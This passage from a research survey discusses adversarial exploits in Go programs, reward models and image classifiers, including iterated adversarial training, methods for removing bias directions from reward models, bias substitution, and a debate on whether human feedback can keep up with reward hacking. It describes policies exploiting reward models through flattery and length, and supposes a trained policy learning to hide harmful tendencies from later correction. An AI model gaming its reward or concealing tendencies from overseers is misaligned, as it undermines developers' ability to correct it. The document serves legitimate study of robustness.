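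The error covers only two or three moves, which Wu thinks is why search corrects it more easily than the error about rings. Tseng and colleagues also found that the attack lost strength faster as KataGo's visits increased. Still, 512 visits is well above the 64 they estimate KataGo needs to be superhuman.

The researchers found the gift attack by taking an early version of the original adversary, from before it specialised in rings, and training it against the December 2023 network. When they told Wu about the result, he checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so this weakness also existed before the search that found it. Nobody seems to have tried to train a new gift attack since the second repair, so it is unclear whether the repaired network learned the general rule or only the positions its developers added.

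### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added examples as people found them. Tseng and colleagues tried a more systematic repair. Starting with the unrepaired KataGo and the original adversary, they trained the victim until its results against the current adversary stopped improving, then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. They did this nine times. While the victim trained, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself.

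The victim quickly learned to beat each new adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the adversary usually learned to win again. The ninth adversary beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training all the adversaries took 26% as much computation as training the victim.

The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight won few games once their victims used 16 or more visits, which made those victims look safer than the others. The ninth adversary later beat them too, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, unless the search that produced the attack was good.

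The researchers also trained a fresh adversary that had seen none of the victim's earlier versions, starting from the same early version that led to the gift attack. It found another ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its progress had levelled off. Another adversary, which started from the finished ring attack, won 91% at 512 visits and also failed at high visits. The nine rounds had therefore given the victim some general protection, but only when it searched a lot.

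The final victim still lost to attacks that used rings, and the repair had also made it worse at ordinary Go. When it played the KataGo network it had started from, with 4,096 visits each, it lost 66% of the games.

One of the attacks on the hardened victim also depended on a setting for how KataGo handles passing. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, reports that changing the setting defeats that adversary. The researchers expect that they would have found a different adversary if they had trained with the other setting.

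Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers could find attacks with less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might reveal such weaknesses without a dedicated attacker.

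### A network without convolutions

Adversarial training doesn't change the network's design, and Wu had suggested that the convolutional layers were part of the problem. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, from scratch and only on games it played against itself.

The program's estimated strength at 32,768 visits is level with the best humans. It won two of its three games against professionals. But after further training, the ring adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against a convolutional network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

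The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, although convolution could still contribute to it in KataGo. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error. They suspect self-play training is the cause.

Wu makes a related point in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings differ in size, in whether they contain an eye and how big it is, in whether the group inside is alive, and in how many liberties each group has, which together produce a huge number of situations. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play explores them well, and the network doesn't seem to apply enough of what it learns there to rings. An adversary needs only one situation that the network misjudges. Once it has found one, it gains little by finding others, so the shape it ends up with is largely a matter of chance.

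### Removing a direction from a reward model

Researchers can also repair a reward model without retraining it. Most reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers $h$ and calculate the score as a weighted sum, $r=w^{\top}h$. If $h$ tends to differ between flawed and good answers along some direction, researchers can stop that direction from affecting the score.

Fein and colleagues found such directions by averaging over pairs of answers. For uncertainty, they took the average list for answers that began with a hedge, subtracted the average for the same answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $p$. They then replaced each answer's list with

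$$h_{\text{null}} = h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The repair worked for length, uncertainty and a bias towards an answer's position in a list of options. After the uncertainty repair, all five reward models preferred plain answers on questions they could rank correctly and hedged answers on those they got wrong. Accuracy on a general benchmark did not fall significantly.

The method did not work well on sycophancy or the preference for particular models' styles. Fein and colleagues suggest that no single direction captures these biases because they depend on context and are mixed up with signs of quality. Agreeing with the user, for example, is a fault only when the user is wrong, while a hedge is worded nearly the same way wherever it appears.

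In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) change the weights $w$ instead of the list and remove several directions at once. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised legal questions and good answers. A language model then added one fault to each answer, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students checked the results. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark of general questions.

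The researchers tested eight reward models and chose the three or four kinds of legal fault that each handled worst. For each kind, they took the training pairs in which the reward model had preferred the flawed answer and averaged the change from good to flawed. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions found in this way, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w-\alpha P w$$

With $\alpha=1$, those directions have no effect on the score. If the score is a weighted sum, this is equivalent to removing the directions from the answer's list, as Fein and colleagues did. But Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model by testing different values, and all eight chosen values were between 1.1 and 2.5. The repaired models therefore penalise the directions they used to reward.

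This can affect a useful feature. Suppose, for example, that the list has two numbers, one for sound reasoning and one for polish, with weights of 2 and 1. Flawed answers that fool the model score higher on both, and the direction from good to flawed is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing it with $\alpha=1$ changes the weights to 0.8 and −0.6. The model no longer rewards the combination that fooled it, but it gives less credit for sound reasoning and now penalises polish.

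On new examples of the targeted faults, the eight reward models preferred the good answer 86% of the time on average, up from 62%. (The paper's summary gives a gain of 21.1 points, slightly less than its detailed results imply.) On the other kinds of fault, the average barely changed, from 80% to 81%. Ordinary retraining on a mixture of general preferences and examples of the targeted faults reached 70% at best on those faults.

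That average includes some losses. Two of the stronger reward models became almost 5 points worse at rejecting polished answers with little substance, a weakness the repair had not targeted. Each misjudged nine more of the 193 pairs than before, so the evidence is weak. But this kind of side effect matters if a policy then trains on the repaired score.

### When a policy moves to the next bias

A repair can leave every other bias exactly as it was and still cause trouble, because a policy goes wherever the score is highest. The following example is invented. A prompt has three kinds of answer, all equally good. The reward model scores plain answers at 0, overconfident ones at 0.5 and long ones at 1. Developers then remove the bonus for length. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would write each kind this often:

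| Kind of answer | Reference policy | Trained before the repair | Trained after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| Long | 10% | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Overconfident | 10% | 0.7% | 94% |

The bonus for overconfidence is 0.5 throughout. Before the repair, it hardly affected the policy because long answers scored even higher. A developer who checked the repaired reward model would find that the length bias was gone and that no other bias had grown.

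*Reward Bias Substitution* calls this effect bias substitution and tests it in real training. Besides ordinary training with the Skywork reward model, the researchers tried subtracting a penalty for length from its score:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. At $\lambda=4$, a 200-token answer loses 8 points. The experiment compared $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

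The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence in its answers to trivia questions and got fewer of them right. Its results on a multiple-choice test of knowledge did not change. Ordinary training had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. Brevity could explain part of the loss in accuracy, since a model that writes less has less room to work towards an answer, but it would not explain the increase in confidence.

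The paper also explains why the usual tests miss this. Developers normally check a repair on a fixed set of answers, but what matters is how the reward model scores the answers that the policy will write after training on it. The researchers prove that no score calculated from the fixed set alone can distinguish three outcomes:

- The repair worked.
- The policy moved to another bias.
- The repair went too far and made the answers worse.

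This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Correcting several biases at once doesn't avoid the problem either if developers still check the result only on fixed answers. They also have to examine the answers that optimisation produces and track features other than those they repaired. The paper recommends doing this with at least two starting policies, using either training or best-of-N selection.

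The researchers reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved or overcorrected it. *HARVE*'s benchmark also consists of fixed pairs, so its results leave the same question open. Go researchers test repairs more strictly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against each of three defences, all of which would have looked successful if tested only against the old adversary.

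### Can human feedback keep up?

Developers can correct a reward model more than once. They can collect new human comparisons of the policy's current answers, retrain the reward model and continue. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the Go research, debated online how far this solves the problem.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that exploitable models would cause many plans for AI safety to fail, because most of them use helper models, such as reward models, to guide a main model. Greenblatt replied that ordinary reward training doesn't need a reward model that resists every attack. If the policy finds an exploit, its answers appear in the next batch that people judge. The judges mark those answers down, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding them. Other exploits may remain, but the reward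 model only has to be accurate about the kind of answers the policy currently writes, and the KL penalty keeps those from changing too quickly.

On this view, a weak reward model requires more human labels but does no lasting harm. Greenblatt added that larger models seem to need fewer labels, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix exploits that make their products worse. His argument holds only if the policy cannot fool the human judges.

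Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary reward training. At worst, he thought, the policy would keep moving from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But he thought correcting nearly every exploit separately could take an enormous number of labels. Suppose exploits vary in ten yes-or-no features, as Wu's rings roughly do. A reward model that learned how each feature matters might need examples of ten changes, while one that learned each combination separately would need examples of all 1,024. Gleave also pointed out that developers collect as few new labels during training as they can, because collecting them is a nuisance.

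They disagreed more about what happens before people correct the reward model. Greenblatt saw little danger in a policy that occasionally exploits it until then. Gleave worried that training might reward some harmful tendency, and that later corrections might teach the policy to hide it instead of removing it. He suggested returning the policy to an earlier version each time people corrected the reward model, so that no rewarded exploit stayed in the policy. This would be slower, but he thought the delay would be a useful measure of how much is lost by using weak reward models.

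The Go results, most of which came later, give each of them some support. As Greenblatt would expect, the victim learned with little effort to resist each attack it had seen. But after nine rounds of correction, it still had not learned to judge rings in general. Go is also a harder test than Greenblatt's argument needs, because a new adversary could use any kind of attack, while a reward model faces only the policy that trains on it.

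Gleave was most doubtful about tasks where people can't judge the output, because a person who can't follow an answer can't correct the reward model's score for it. Greenblatt thought his argument also covered methods in which AI systems help people to judge. Gleave replied that those helpers could be exploited too. The best solution he could see was a helper that reports uncertainty on strange inputs, which he thought would be hard to build, but easier than one that nothing can fool.

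### When new labels confirm the error

Greenblatt's condition can also fail on simple tasks, because raters share some of the reward model's errors. In the previous notation, the reward model overrates a feature by $b$ and raters overrate it by $c$. New labels pull $b$ towards $c$. If each round closes half the gap, then

$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\tfrac12\,(c-b_t)$$

Gibberish does not appeal to people, so $c$ is zero or less. An error of $b=2$ falls to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 over three rounds. In practice, one round might be enough, since nearly every rater would reject the gibberish and the labels would be consistent.

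If raters overrate flattery by 1, a reward model's error of 2 falls to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 over three rounds, but it never falls below 1. If developers first edit the reward model to remove the bias, so that $b$ starts at zero, the new labels reintroduce it, and $b$ reaches 0.875 after three rounds.

New feedback can undo a repair. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users included an extra reward signal based on users' ratings. This additional feedback did not prevent the flattery and may have contributed to it. To correct an error that raters share, developers need labels from people who don't share it.

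## Are the Go exploits off-manifold and the reward-model biases on-distribution?

New labels can correct a reward model only on the kinds of answer that people label, so it matters where an exploit lies. A natural guess is that the Go exploits lie off the manifold, outside the set of natural inputs, while reward models' biases towards length or flattery lie in the middle of the data distribution. Researchers worked out this distinction for image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture, and their experiments offer a way to test both parts of the guess.

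### Pictures on and off the manifold

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network err, usually a picture changed so slightly that a person still sees the same object. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether such pictures stay on the manifold. To know the manifold exactly, they wrote a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifts, slants, resizes and rotates them at random. The manifold is the set of all pictures the program can draw.

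They attacked their classifiers in two ways. The ordinary attack could change every pixel by a limited amount. When the researchers searched for the closest picture that the program could have drawn, they almost always got the original letter back, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. The other attack changed the program's settings instead of the pixels. Let $z$ be the settings that produce a picture, $\mathrm{dec}$ the program, $f$ the classifier and $y$ the correct letter. The attack looks for a change $\zeta$ that solves

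$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta$$

Here $\mathcal L$ measures the classifier's error and $\eta$ limits how far any one setting can move. The result is a letter that the program could have drawn, but tilted or stretched so that the classifier misclassifies it. Such letters exist, though they were much harder to find.

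Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the classifiers made fewer errors on new images and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the ordinary attack worked about as well as before. They conclude that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors, the kind measured by any test on fresh data. They found similar patterns with handwritten characters and pictures of clothes, although there they could only approximate the manifold. With faces the approximation was poor, and most of the supposedly on-manifold pictures looked unrealistic.

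If reward-model biases were errors of this kind, more accurate reward models should be less biased. The evidence is mixed. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the Allen Institute's reward model was nearly as accurate on mathematics as the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, but it favoured a user's wrong suggestion more than twice as often. However, these two models differ in many ways, whereas Stutz and colleagues changed only the amount of training data.

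A bigger obstacle is that Stutz and colleagues count a classifier's answer as an on-manifold error only if it differs from the most probable label in the data. For a reward model, the labels are people's choices. If most raters choose the flattering answer, a reward model that scores it higher is correct by this definition, and more data of the same kind would not change that ranking.

### Which attacks do more damage?

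Networks can be vulnerable on the manifold as well as off it. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. They calculated the directions in which photographs of one class vary most and least, then limited each attack to 500 directions of one kind or the other.

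With the same limit on the size of the change, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 12% when restricted to the directions in which natural photographs vary most, and to 22% when restricted to those in which they vary least. With no restriction on direction, accuracy fell to 5%. Classifiers therefore make many errors along the directions in which natural photographs vary. But those directions form a flat surface while the manifold is crumpled, so the altered photographs may still lie off the manifold.

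Xiao and colleagues also attacked by changing the settings of a generative model, a network that produces new pictures, much as Stutz and colleagues had done. They then trained classifiers on examples of each attack. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier trained on | Unaltered pictures | Ordinary attack | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures only | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
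| Ordinary attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Generative attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Both kinds of attack | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

The generative attack in the first row could change the pixels by any amount, so that row does not show that on-manifold attacks are stronger. On handwritten digits, it was the weaker of the two attacks against a standard classifier. In the other rows, training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. The same was true on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. If reward models behave similarly, training them to reject gibberish will do little to stop them from rewarding flattery.

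*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers a geometric explanation of why the easiest attacks leave the manifold. Suppose a network has to separate pictures of cats from pictures of guacamole. Its decision boundary is the surface where it switches from one answer to the other. Training constrains only where this surface passes relative to real pictures, all of which lie on or near the manifold.

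According to Shamir and colleagues, training first pulls the whole boundary close to the manifold. It then makes shallow dimples, so the boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. The network's confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, because this lets training fit the labels with shallower dimples. A tiny perpendicular step is therefore enough to make the network classify a cat as guacamole. The step looks like faint noise instead of something green because it does not lead towards real pictures of guacamole.

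This account does not carry over easily to Go or to text. An attacker can change a pixel by 1%, but has to place a whole stone or write a whole token. Even one stone can change who is winning, so Go may have no equivalent of a tiny change that leaves the position essentially the same.

### Errors based on useful features

Being off the manifold also does not mean that an error comes from noise that the network picked up by accident. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples often exploit features that really do predict the correct label. They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ calculated from an input, scaled to average zero over the data. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the feature is useful if

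$$\mathbb E\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

for some positive $\rho$, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that satisfies the first condition, whether or not it satisfies the second.

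To test whether networks rely on features that are useful but not robust, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the photograph slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and about 10% for guessing.

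With random labels, the features people can see in the pictures might still have helped a little, so the researchers also assigned new labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The visible features then consistently pointed to the wrong class, yet the new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. The small alterations must therefore have carried information that is true of real cats.

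Shamir and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that training on the altered pictures reproduces nearly the same decision boundary. They say this does not necessarily contradict the original explanation. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples do not use predictive features, since another researcher has built such examples.

People may detect more of these features than their own answers suggest. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial picture. For most of the pictures, they guessed correctly more often than chance, so they could partly predict the machine's errors without making those errors themselves.

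The definitions of useful and robust features also fit some reward-model biases. For pairs of answers in which only one contains jargon, let $y$ be $+1$ if raters chose that answer and $-1$ if they chose the other. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, so $y$ averaged $0.544-0.456=0.088$, which made jargon a weak but useful feature. When GPT-4o added jargon to an answer and changed little else, people chose the version with added jargon only 20.9% of the time, so the average fell to $0.209-0.791=-0.582$. Jargon stopped being useful once a writer could add it at will, as a policy can. Unlike the alterations to photographs, jargon is visible to anyone.

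KataGo's error about rings may have a similar origin. If Wu's explanation is right, the network counts liberties in a way that works for nearly every group in its training games and fails only when a group forms a ring.

### The robot that wins by lying down

The most direct evidence about unusual inputs in games comes from simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played a blocker trying to stop a two-legged runner from crossing a finish line. It trained for less than 3% as long as the runner had and never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games against this runner, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

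To check that the runner lost because of what it observed, the researchers gave it a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real position. Blindfolded this way, the runner did worse against a normal blocker, which won 78% of games. But it won 99% of games against the adversary, which lies on the ground and doesn't physically obstruct it.

The researchers then measured how unusual the victim's activations were when it played the adversary. They recorded the activations inside a victim's network over 20,000 time steps of play against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and used it to calculate how probable the activations were against other opponents. The activations were least probable against the adversary and only slightly more probable against an opponent that moved at random.

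Random opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. In a penalty shoot-out they won 30% to 50%, so unusual behaviour was sometimes enough to win there. To beat most victims, though, an opponent had to be unusual in a particular way. Similarly, carefully selected gibberish fools a reward model that random tokens do not.

An opponent can also be unusual for the victim without exploiting it. In sumo between two-legged robots, normal opponents from other training runs produced activations in the victim about as improbable as those from random play. The adversary could not lie down, because falling meant losing, and knelt in the middle of the ring instead. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, this adversary did worse than normal opponents.

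Adversaries did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots, where the victim receives 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues had expected victims to be more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their observations. The comparison supports this, although four-legged robots may just be harder to topple.

Nobody seems to have made the same probability measurement for KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared how accurately it predicted the result against the adversary and in self-play, but this measures KataGo's error, not how unusual the positions were. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's predictions were worse than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

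### Strange compared with what?

"Strange" can mean unlike the victim's training data, unlike human behaviour, or unlike any natural input. An exploit can be strange in one sense and ordinary in another.

By the first comparison, KataGo's rings are rare but do occur. Based on Wu's estimate of how often they arise naturally, up to 57,000 of KataGo's 57 million training games might have contained a large ring that was not otherwise safe. Even if KataGo had misjudged the result of every one of those games, its accuracy across all games would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points, which would be easy to overlook.

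Some of those games may also have trained the network to treat doomed rings as safe. Both players in self-play use the same network, so if one copy neglects a doomed ring, the other may fail to attack it. The ring then survives, and the game becomes training evidence that it was safe. This is only an inference from how self-play works, but if it is correct, rarity is only part of the problem.

KataGo's training data also changed. After the first repair, its self-play games contained rings more often than Wu thinks they arise naturally, so rings as a class were no longer especially rare in training. Tseng and colleagues still beat the repaired networks with other rings, which were unfamiliar only in their particular shapes.

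A policy can give answers of a kind common in the reward model's training data, such as flattering ones, but give them far more often than they appear there. Beigi and colleagues found that reward training roughly doubled how often their model gave in to users, though they compared it with the model before training, not with the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues did compare with the preference data, and found that lists were about six times as common in the trained policy's answers. Some individual answers also differ from the earlier data, since Miao and colleagues found that answers with common faults were outliers inside their InfoRM reward model.

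An exploit can also be compared with what people normally do, which is a different standard. The Go adversary's opening looks bizarre to people, but so did AlphaGo's move 37, which was a good move. A human beginner's mistakes are common among people, yet they are probably rare in the self-play games of a program as strong as KataGo. Exploits in games can also look ordinary. *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, 2021) introduces ways to train adversaries that are hard to distinguish from harmless players, partly by having them imitate other players.

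The positions in the ring attack are natural inputs in the sense that the rules of Go allow them and ordinary legal moves lead to them. Unlike any legal ring, some of the altered pictures that Stutz and colleagues studied have a probability of exactly zero, because they change background pixels that are always the same in real data. A person might still call the adversary's games unnatural because no sensible player would produce them, but that again compares them with human behaviour.

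The ring attack is therefore better described as "rare in the training data" than as "off-manifold", a term that fits the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues' search produced. "On-distribution" fits a single padded or flattering answer, but not the whole output of a policy that has learned to write such answers whenever possible.

### Who makes the same mistake?

Both labels describe only the input, so the table below also shows whether the person judging it makes the same error as the machine. None of the studies groups exploits this way, and some of the placements are uncertain.

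| | The human judge does not share the error | The human judge shares the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Input is ordinary for the victim** | Added jargon; probably the style of one language model | Flattery about a personal dispute; persuasive support for a difficult misconception |
| **Input is unusual for the victim** | Rings in Go; gibberish; answers without punctuation | Altered pictures that a viewer sees only briefly |

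The least certain placement is that of the preference Fein and colleagues found for answers in the style typical of Qwen2.5-7B. This preference may only reflect the quality of those answers, in which case it is not an error. They also did not ask people to judge the same answers. If raters also liked the style for its own sake, the example belongs in the next column.

Unusual inputs that also mislead people are harder to find. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made some in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by altering photographs to fool ten image classifiers at once. They added a layer to the classifiers that blurred each picture towards its edges, as the human eye does. A person could notice the changes on a screen, but an unhurried viewer would still call the object the same thing.

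Thirty-eight people then saw pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. The noise could have caused this just by making the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also showed control pictures in which only the alterations were flipped upside down. These had the same amount of noise but hardly affected the classifiers. In the cat and dog session, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the controls.

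In another test, both answers offered to viewers were wrong. The researchers might alter a picture of an aeroplane so that the classifiers leaned towards "dog", then ask viewers whether they had seen a cat or a dog. Viewers chose the intended answer more often than chance, so the alterations pushed people and machines towards the same wrong answer.

People generally named the altered pictures correctly when they had no time limit, so whether a judge shares an error can depend on how much time the judge has. This may also be true of text, such as the long passages that Wen and colleagues' raters had to check in three minutes. Who the judge is also matters. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, the language model Llama 405B accepted many answers with nonsense in the middle, while people rejected them.

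To predict whether a person will recognise an exploit, it is more useful to know whether they share the system's error than how unusual the input is. People mostly rejected added jargon but rated flattering replies about their own disputes more highly, though both are ordinary text. Among unusual inputs, people can recognise gibberish and see that a ring of Go stones is doomed, but Elsayed and colleagues got hurried viewers to misname altered pictures.

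A person can miss a model's error without sharing it. If a reward model favours the phrasing of Qwen2.5-7B and a reader has no preference about it, nothing in a favoured answer will look wrong to the reader. To notice the bias, the reader would have to rank several answers without seeing their scores and then compare that ranking with the reward model's.

How unusual an exploit looks is more useful for predicting whether people will come across it. Regular chatbot users are likely to receive padded or flattering answers, even if they don't recognise them as exploits. Few Go players would see KataGo ignore a large, threatened ring unless they or their opponent had set out to build one.
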